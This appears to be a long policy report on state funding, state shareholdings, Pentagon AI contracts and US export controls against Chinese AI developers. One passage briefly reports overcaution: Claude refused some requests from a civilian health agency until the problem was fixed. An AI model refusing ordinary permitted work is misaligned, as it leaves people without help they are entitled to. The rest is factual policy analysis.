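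These results make it hard to argue that officials simply waste the money, but the economists could not assign investments at random. A state investor may bring a company government customers, easier permits and a sign of official favour, any of which could speed its growth and attract private money. Small firms also find it easier to grow quickly in percentage terms.

Cash subsidies look much worse. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examined the subsidies that Chinese companies listed on the stock market declared in their accounts from 2007 to 2018. It sorted the subsidies by purpose and compared them with each company's productivity, meaning its output for a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive companies tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies labelled for research or new equipment did not raise productivity growth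 either, though subsidies as a whole increased employment in the year of payment.

Some officials may have subsidised companies that were already heading for trouble, which would make the subsidies look more harmful than they were. Listed companies are also older and larger than most AI start-ups. A government that wants a domestic chip supply may accept low productivity for years, so low productivity does not by itself show that a security policy has failed. Still, the study weakens the claim that Chinese officials can reliably find the most promising firms and improve them with cash.

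The best evidence that public money can draw in private money comes from defence research in rich countries. The effect is hard to isolate because governments often fund industries that are already growing, so public and private spending rise together for reasons unrelated to the subsidy. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, addresses this problem by using changes in military research budgets. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, American defence spending rose for reasons unrelated to any particular industry's prospects. Using industry data from OECD countries and records of French companies, the paper finds that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by about 5%.

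The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. Suppose the government funds $1 billion of research in an industry and companies fund $4 billion. A 10% increase in public money costs $100 million and raises private spending by about 5%, or $200 million. The same percentages give absurd results for American AI, where private money far exceeds public money. If the government funded $3 billion of AI work, an extra $300 million would supposedly attract $14 billion on top of 2025's private investment of $285.9 billion. The estimate comes from industries where the state was a major funder and often the main customer. It supports public funding for military AI research that has few private backers, but provides little evidence for or against general support for companies like OpenAI.

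### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel is the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors in the United States, and by 2025 it was struggling. In early August that year, Donald Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over Tan's ties to China. The two met on 11 August, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would become a shareholder.

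The government agreed to take 433.3 million new Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. It funded this without new money from Congress, using $5.7 billion of CHIPS Act grants that it had awarded Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. According to a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*, the parties apparently set the price by dividing the unpaid awards by the number of shares that would make up 9.9%.

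Trump said the United States had paid nothing for its Intel shares, while Intel described an investment of $8.9 billion. The shares' actual cost depends on how much of the grant money Intel would have received anyway.

| Way of counting | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the agreement | $8.9 billion | $20.47 |
| Market value at that day's closing price | $10.7 billion | $24.80 |
| Extra public spending, if Intel would have earned all its grants | $0 | $0 |
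| Extra public spending, if Intel would have earned none of the unpaid CHIPS money | $5.7 billion | $13.15 |

The last row leaves out the Secure Enclave money because Intel still has to do that work. A neutral party holds about a third of the shares in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in the programme, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The government also gave up something of some value, its right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. Even so, it paid much less than the market price for the shares on any of these assumptions.

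To get its shares, the government gave up influence over what Intel does with the money. Under the original grants, Intel had to build factories to get paid. It now has the remaining CHIPS money without those conditions, and the shares carry few rights. The government has no board seat or special access to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. Its main protection is a five-year right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms. At the share price of early November 2026, using that right would cost the other shareholders about $8 billion, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep its majority.

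Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit show how the Commerce Department pressured Intel. David Shapiro, a lawyer for the department, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to notes described by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Shapiro also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for instance in winning customers. Intel's board did not find the proposed terms attractive, according to its minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

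The shareholder, Richard Paisner, accuses Intel's board of giving in to extortion. The company's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Another argument in the case is that a federal agency needs permission from Congress to become part-owner of a listed company. A judge was due to hear the parties on 10 December 2026.

The government's stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The November value is still 2.75 times the price in the agreement. But the government would have to sell to realise that gain, and a large sale would weaken the company that the stake is meant to support.

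Intel's share price is also a poor measure of the policy. The chip designers Arm and Marvell set records in the same month and then fell by similar amounts, so much of the movement reflected investors' changing hopes for AI. Intel did rise faster than the main index of chip stocks in the first year. Patterson and Mallaby point to reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had urged the heads of other technology companies to consider Intel as a supplier. They also note that Intel had cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, although the policy began partly as a jobs programme. A fairer test would be whether large customers move their most advanced chips to Intel's American factories and stay there without a cabinet member urging them to.

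Government ownership can deter customers too. Days after the deal, Intel warned investors that the government's stake could have "adverse consequences", as SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to US government’s investment* (2025) reported. Intel makes most of its sales abroad, where governments may treat it differently now that the US government is its largest shareholder.

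Between January 2025 and July 2026 the administration announced 30 deals involving shares or similar rights, worth $26.7 billion, according to CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. Intel accounts for a third of that value. Nine of the first sixteen deals were with miners of critical minerals. The announced total again exceeds the signed one. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced stakes in nine quantum-computing companies within a week, but Roytburg found that these deals were closer to outline terms than to finished agreements. The government does not publish a full list of what it owns.

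### Proposals for state shares in AI companies

Intel needed money, and the government already owed it some. The leading AI developers can raise far more from investors than Washington has offered any of them, so proposals for the government to take shares in these companies have a different purpose, which in most cases is to give the public part of the profits from AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first suggested government shareholdings in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. By June, officials were discussing a plan for companies to hand over shares voluntarily, perhaps to fund a dividend for every household.

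On 5 June Trump publicly supported government shareholdings in AI companies. He told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies" and that he had spoken to all of them (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). On 4 June a person familiar with the matter had told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing shares with the administration. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported the same in July.

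OpenAI's executives had by then suggested giving the US government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March, so the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might extend to other developers. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion at its valuation then.

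Sums that are large for the companies would be modest when divided among the public. If the government sold 5% of OpenAI at that valuation and split the money among about 340 million Americans, each would get a single payment of about $125. A regular dividend would need profits, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

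A company that gives away shares gets no cash in return, so OpenAI must have expected some other benefit. Altman presents the idea as a way to spread the gains from AI. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that OpenAI wanted to show investors before its stock-market listing that the US government supported it and would help it win contracts. Mallaby's co-host, Rebecca Patterson, was less convinced that the company was short of money. Nobody outside the talks can be sure of the motive, but what happened at Intel makes Mallaby's suspicion reasonable. A government that owns shares may also find it harder to let the company fail, which lowers the risk for other investors.

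Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to take far more. Under a bill announced on 2 June, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. Each company would issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to a public fund, which would then own half the company. At OpenAI's March valuation, the fund's half would be worth $426 billion. The fund would also have votes and board seats so that it could block decisions that might harm the public. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also wants the government to take half, and dismissed a smaller voluntary stake as "tip money".

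David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's chief AI adviser, objected to government ownership on principle. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion" in which officials could use AI to watch citizens, distort the historical record and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. On this view, America would gain little by beating China if it ended up with a Chinese-style system of social control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reported that Sacks also worried about what Democrats might do with the shares. That worry is realistic. In October, Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

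The objection applies most strongly to Sanders's plan, which deliberately gives the government control. A 5% stake without votes would not let officials decide how a model answers users. They could still pressure the company, as they did Intel before the government owned any shares, but they have that power with or without a stake. Even a small stake creates a further conflict of interest when the government also regulates the company.

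Supporters of the voluntary plan have not explained its legal basis. Deutscher reports that the plan may need an act of Congress. The Commerce Department was able to give Intel money that Congress had already approved for chips, but there is no similar fund for AI developers and no obvious agency to hold their shares.

By early December 2026 no leading American AI developer had announced an agreement to give or sell shares to the government, and Sanders's bill had not become law. The US government owned part of a chipmaker but had only discussed taking shares in AI developers, whereas the Chinese state, through its funds and companies, had bought shares in leading developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot.

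### The Senate's limits on Pentagon stakes

The Pentagon has made its own investments, including $400 million in the rare-earths company MP Materials in July 2025 and $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of the defence contractor L3Harris in April 2026. Senators responded with a set of rules in their draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. They would allow the Office of Strategic Capital to buy shares, but within limits:

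- The office could use its new share-buying account only for critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.
- It could supply at most 40% of the equity investment in a company, so if it put in $400 million, others would have to put in at least $600 million.
- It could invest no more than $500 million in any one company.
- The Pentagon could not hold board seats or votes, and it would have to check for conflicts of interest before paying.

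The bill would authorise $250 million for the account in its first year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren drafted an amendment that would also forbid investing in companies in which certain senior officials have a significant interest.

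These rules would have stopped the L3Harris investment if it had come from the new account, because it was too large and in the wrong industry. They would also rule out a stake in a frontier AI company. Even without the limit on industries, $500 million would buy only about 0.06% of OpenAI at its March valuation.

The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, thinks the limits are better than none but opposes the power because it would give the Pentagon a permanent legal route to owning private companies. A committee staff member defended the power to reporters as one tool for industries that China dominates, where rebuilding American supply could take more than a decade. That argument is reasonable for mines, which struggle to attract private money when Chinese supplies are cheap, but much weaker for AI developers, which have had no trouble attracting it.

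The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk. By early December, the two chambers of Congress had not yet agreed on a final text. The limits would apply to the Pentagon, but the Intel shares belong to the Commerce Department. A separate House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, would provide a legal framework for share purchases across the executive branch and retroactively approve the existing ones.

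## Military contracts with frontier AI companies

The US government has been a customer of frontier AI developers since at least 2024, when its intelligence and defence agencies began to use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon pays little by the companies' standards. The harder negotiations have been about how the military may use a model and what the supplier must do beyond providing it.

### From a stated need to a classified network

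In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that it wanted "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", from combat and intelligence to office systems. Agentic software carries out a task in several steps with little supervision.

The Pentagon used prototype agreements because its need was too broad to suit ordinary procurement, in which officials specify a product and invite bids. Prototype agreements are a kind of other transaction agreement, a contract form exempt from most procurement rules. The company builds a trial version for the military to test. If the trial succeeds, and companies competed for the original award, officials can order the full product without another competition.

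A company and its model must pass several checks before they can handle sensitive data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes the checks on Anthropic:

- The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects.
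- In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.
- Before each new model goes into use, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and its answers to realistic requests. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

Anthropic gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that deals directly with the military. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the copy, switch it off or read what the military types into it. Ordinary customers use Claude through Anthropic's servers, so they can lose access to a model immediately, as happened in June 2026.

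The Pentagon grades its cloud networks by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers data classified as secret. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

Many military users access the models through other companies' products. Claude became available on classified networks as part of Maven, a set of military software tools from the data company Palantir. The Pentagon also opened its own unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and wants to give its three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading models. A developer's direct contracts therefore cover only part of its military sales.

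### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years.

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, and it may spend far less. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, the four companies compete for task orders, or orders for particular pieces of work. If one company won only three orders, worth $15 million, $10 million and $5 million, it would earn $30 million of its $200 million ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, which limits what the Pentagon can spend but is a poor guide to what the companies will earn.

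In September 2026, the news site The Intercept published details of the work in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that include combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to keep refining those models for military problems.

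Much of the rest is advice. The companies brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google must also teach seminars on using AI responsibly and report on how America's adversaries use it.

The Pentagon, in turn, may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for future AI use. A developer that knows what the military will want next year can start building it early, so this information could be worth more than the first few orders.

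The companies must also forecast the risks of future AI models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised lower standards for military AI in her work with Myers West, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the developers, because they know their unreleased models best. But a company that hopes to sell its next model also has good reason to play down the model's faults, so the military would need independent tests to check the forecast. It already tests each Claude model before use, but such tests cannot replace a forecast made a year earlier.

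In an amendment dated 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, OpenAI also agreed to place its own engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world. The amendment's "System Oversight" section is completely blacked out. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

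Two other documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its models refuse as few military requests as possible. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such term.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) for the Pentagon, which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The military was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

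A usage policy lists what customers promise not to do with a supplier's product. Anthropic had written a looser one for the Pentagon than for the public. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out two uses.

| | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | Laws, court rulings and the government's own rules | Terms that the company writes and the customer accepts |
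| Offensive cyber operations | Open to the military, within the law | Open to the military |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Open wherever the law leaves a gap | Off limits |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Open, within the laws of war and Pentagon policy | Off limits |

Defense One (2026) interprets the instruction to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to any use of force.

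How much the clause permits therefore depends on the law, which leaves wide gaps, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Agencies may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep what they pick up while targeting foreigners and then search it for particular people. They may also buy data from companies and analyse nearly all of it as they like. The main exception is certain mobile-phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018. Reading millions of purchased messages was too expensive until recently, but a language model can now do it, and could give every citizen a score for presumed loyalty without anyone breaking the law.

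The post found no act of Congress that deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" is agreeing to limits that the Pentagon can later change. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

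The authors are anonymous and not lawyers, though they consulted an expert in national security law. They had seen only the parts of OpenAI's contract that the company published.

OpenAI disputes their conclusion. It told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It has also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But the contract's opening clause allows use "for all lawful purposes" without specifying a date, and the expert doubted that a court would infer one. Outsiders cannot determine whether later legal changes would loosen the limits without the full text.

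The Pentagon's case is about control in an emergency. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to depend on such a call. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had other suppliers, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it.

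Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. It had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, but the two sides could not agree on the ones covering these weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

A usage policy is a weaker safeguard than this dispute suggests. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it relied on the military's promise to follow them. A model's training can restrict users more directly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A contract clause allowing "any lawful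 use" removes the promise, but the model may still refuse. To keep its limits under such a clause, a supplier would need the right to build them into the model or the software around it. OpenAI says it has kept control of those safeguards, but it has published too little to show whether they would block a lawful order.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Four of them develop models: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection. The others are Nvidia and the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle.

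Some accounts, including Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), put the number of companies at seven, and others put it at eight. The counts differ because the morning's press release named seven companies and Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The agreements were at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts, while others were still working out the details. The Pentagon did not announce what it would pay, if anything, or when the models would be ready. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had still released no meaningful information about limits on misuse.

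Michael presented the agreements as a lesson from the break with Anthropic, and said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In the January strategy, Hegseth had already told managers to buy systems with replaceable parts, so that another company could connect a new model without the original contractor's help. He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main test for choosing suppliers. The 30-day target leaves little time for security checks. A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

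The Pentagon cannot necessarily replace one AI supplier with another, even when it has several. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model at the time of the announcement, despite the ban.

### What an award is worth to the supplier

The Pentagon requested $961.6 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). That category is much wider than AI, so it sets only a loose upper bound on what the Pentagon planned to spend on frontier models. If all four July 2025 awards run for two years, their combined ceilings allow $400 million a year, or about 1.2% of the $33.7 billion.

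The awards look even smaller next to the companies' sales. Anthropic's award can bring in at most $100 million a year. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and the filing lists revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A week later, Nolan reported that an amended filing added the third quarter (2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table converts each period's revenue to a yearly rate and compares the award with it.

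| Period | Revenue | Yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 4.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $32.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $68 billion | 0.15% |

The award was worth up to 4% of Anthropic's sales when the company won it. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was taking in as much revenue about every 26 hours as the award could pay over two years. To equal the same share of sales, the award would have had to grow to about $2.8 billion a year.

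The Pentagon is too small a customer to gain much by threatening to leave. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of that, or an average of $1.7 billion each. The award could have brought in at most $75 million over the same months. During the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which was easier to do with so little revenue at stake.

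The Pentagon buys more than the award covers. Anthropic's executives said in March 2026 court filings that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue from Pentagon work alone was at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even if the amount were $900 million, it would be less than 3% of what the company earned in nine months.

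The government has more power over a supplier's other customers. The same executives warned that Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon, and that the total loss could reach several billion dollars. They were asking a court for help, so they had reason to choose high figures. Anthropic's revenue then grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The company still lists this risk in its filing, warning that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

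So the Pentagon cannot easily use contracts of this size to make a leading developer do what it wants. It has more influence over a young company such as Reflection, for which $100 million a year could be a large share of sales, and over any developer that wants to sell to the rest of the defence industry.

### Police contracts in China

Chinese police forces can offer AI companies large amounts of data that the companies could not easily buy and can reuse in other products. A facial-recognition company needs video of many faces from many angles, and the police have it. In a 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company that trains software on such images to follow suspects between cameras can adapt it to follow shoppers around a store.

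Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether this access leads to more commercial software. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those the firms had won from the police and other public-security agencies. They counted each firm's products using the official register in which Chinese companies must record new software, and used a machine-learning program to sort the products into commercial, government and general ones.

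The economists studied only firms that had won public-security work. Comparing them with firms that had no contracts would mislead, because police forces probably choose better firms and a contract also brings money, reputation and official contacts. They called a contract "data-rich" if the area around the agency had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They measured how each firm's output changed after its first contract, then compared the two groups. Both groups gained a police customer, so any extra growth in the data-rich group is more likely to come from the data.

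Three years after a contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products if the contract was data-scarce and about 7.7 more if it was data-rich. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2% of the firms' commercial output before the contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products than data-scarce ones, so the police work did not displace commercial software.

The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, which could have produced the same pattern. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result held when the economists controlled for age, funding and earlier output. Firms also seem to have valued the data. More of them bid for data-rich contracts, and at lower prices, which suggests they counted access to the video as part of their compensation.

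The study counts products and cannot measure their revenue. The sorting program identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, although the results held under stricter sorting rules. The finding also comes from a technology that learns from faces. Today's language models learn mostly from text, code and practice tasks, so police video would help them much less.

The state was probably also a more important customer for these firms than the Pentagon is for Anthropic. Those with public-security contracts had an average capitalisation of about $26 million, so a single contract could change a firm's prospects.

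Hegseth wants the Pentagon to make more use of its own data. The January strategy describes two decades of combat data as an advantage that no other military can copy, and it requires officials to justify any refusal to share data within the department. The released contracts let the AI companies receive some test datasets. But a company cannot put classified combat video into a model it sells to the public, so American developers are likely to gain less for their commercial products from military work than the Chinese firms gained from working with the police.

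## Export controls and blacklists against Chinese AI developers

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI developers mainly by keeping advanced chips from them. The Commerce Department began with a limit on chip performance in October 2022. It has since added rules to close the gaps that chip designers, smugglers and Chinese customers found.

| Measure | Trigger | What needs a licence | Main ways around it |
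|---|---|---|---|
| Chip thresholds | A chip's performance | Sales to China, and to Chinese companies' branches abroad | Chips just below the limit; smuggling |
| Foreign direct product rule | American technology in the making of a foreign chip | The same sales, from any country | A false account of who the chip is for |
| Entity List | The buyer's name | Sales to that buyer of anything under US export rules | New companies and unlisted affiliates |
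| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | The amount of computing a data centre supplies to Chinese companies | Advanced chips for that data centre | Small separate sites; hidden customers |

### Thresholds and foreign-made chips

The Commerce Department rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance relative to their area.

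Nvidia has twice designed chips to stay within the limits. The 2022 rule was also based on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the H800, which does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. The department dropped the link test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. But the H20 has very fast memory, which matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering users, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too.

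The October 2023 rules also covered more chipmaking equipment. The department extended the licence requirement for this equipment from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Controls that covered only exports from the United States would miss most of Nvidia's AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software for a Chinese customer. The seller needs a US licence even if the chip never enters the United States.

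This rule depends on the factory knowing who its real customer is. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had reportedly made it for another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. The Commerce Department now presumes that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise.

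The department has also had to clarify how the thresholds apply to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023 a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Some sellers may have thought the older requirement no longer applied either. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

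According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the department said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the older requirement had applied all along. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that "bona fide operators" of data centres could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips they already had, though the guidance did not define the term.

### The Entity List

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote, and it can act on a risk without proving an offence. When the government listed the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" that chips would reach unauthorised users but made no finding that any had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity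 List* (2026).

Selling the best American chips to an AI developer in China already requires a licence, so blacklisting the developer adds less than the term suggests. It extends the licence requirement to ordinary servers and commercial software, and makes it much harder to get a licence for the chips that the American government lets other Chinese companies buy. The Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025, and the company was still releasing competitive models in November 2026.

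The list names individual companies, so a listed company can try to buy through an affiliate. In September 2025 the department responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The United States suspended the rule six weeks later, in November, for one year in return for a pause in Chinese controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026.

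### Chips that stay abroad

Chinese developers can rent chips in Malaysian data centres and use them over the internet, without owning them or importing them into China. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice.

Formally the rule controls the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

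- "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.
- The rule also applies when an operator later switches existing chips to Chinese customers.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

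The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, each of which has the same TPP as an H100, so a cluster of that size in Malaysia would have 2.7 times the TPP allowed.

The rule should hinder training large models more than running them for users. An operator could comply by giving a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites. Each site could run its own copy of a model to answer users' requests, but the arrangement is much less useful for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule is also weaker against a customer who hides behind a company registered elsewhere, because it applies only if the supplier knows, or has good reason to know, who is using the chips.

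Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". Chinese companies had rented such chips openly for years, so an operator that signed a contract in 2024 has some grounds to argue that it broke no rule.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The bureau normally writes its own export rules, so the announcement suggests that the push came from elsewhere in the administration.

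### Nvidia's licences and Washington's share

Between 2022 and 2025, the US government refused licences to export advanced AI chips to China by default. It has since allowed sales of some of these chips in exchange for payment.

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would license H20 exports after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had issued no regulation to collect the money. The arrangement was also legally questionable, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

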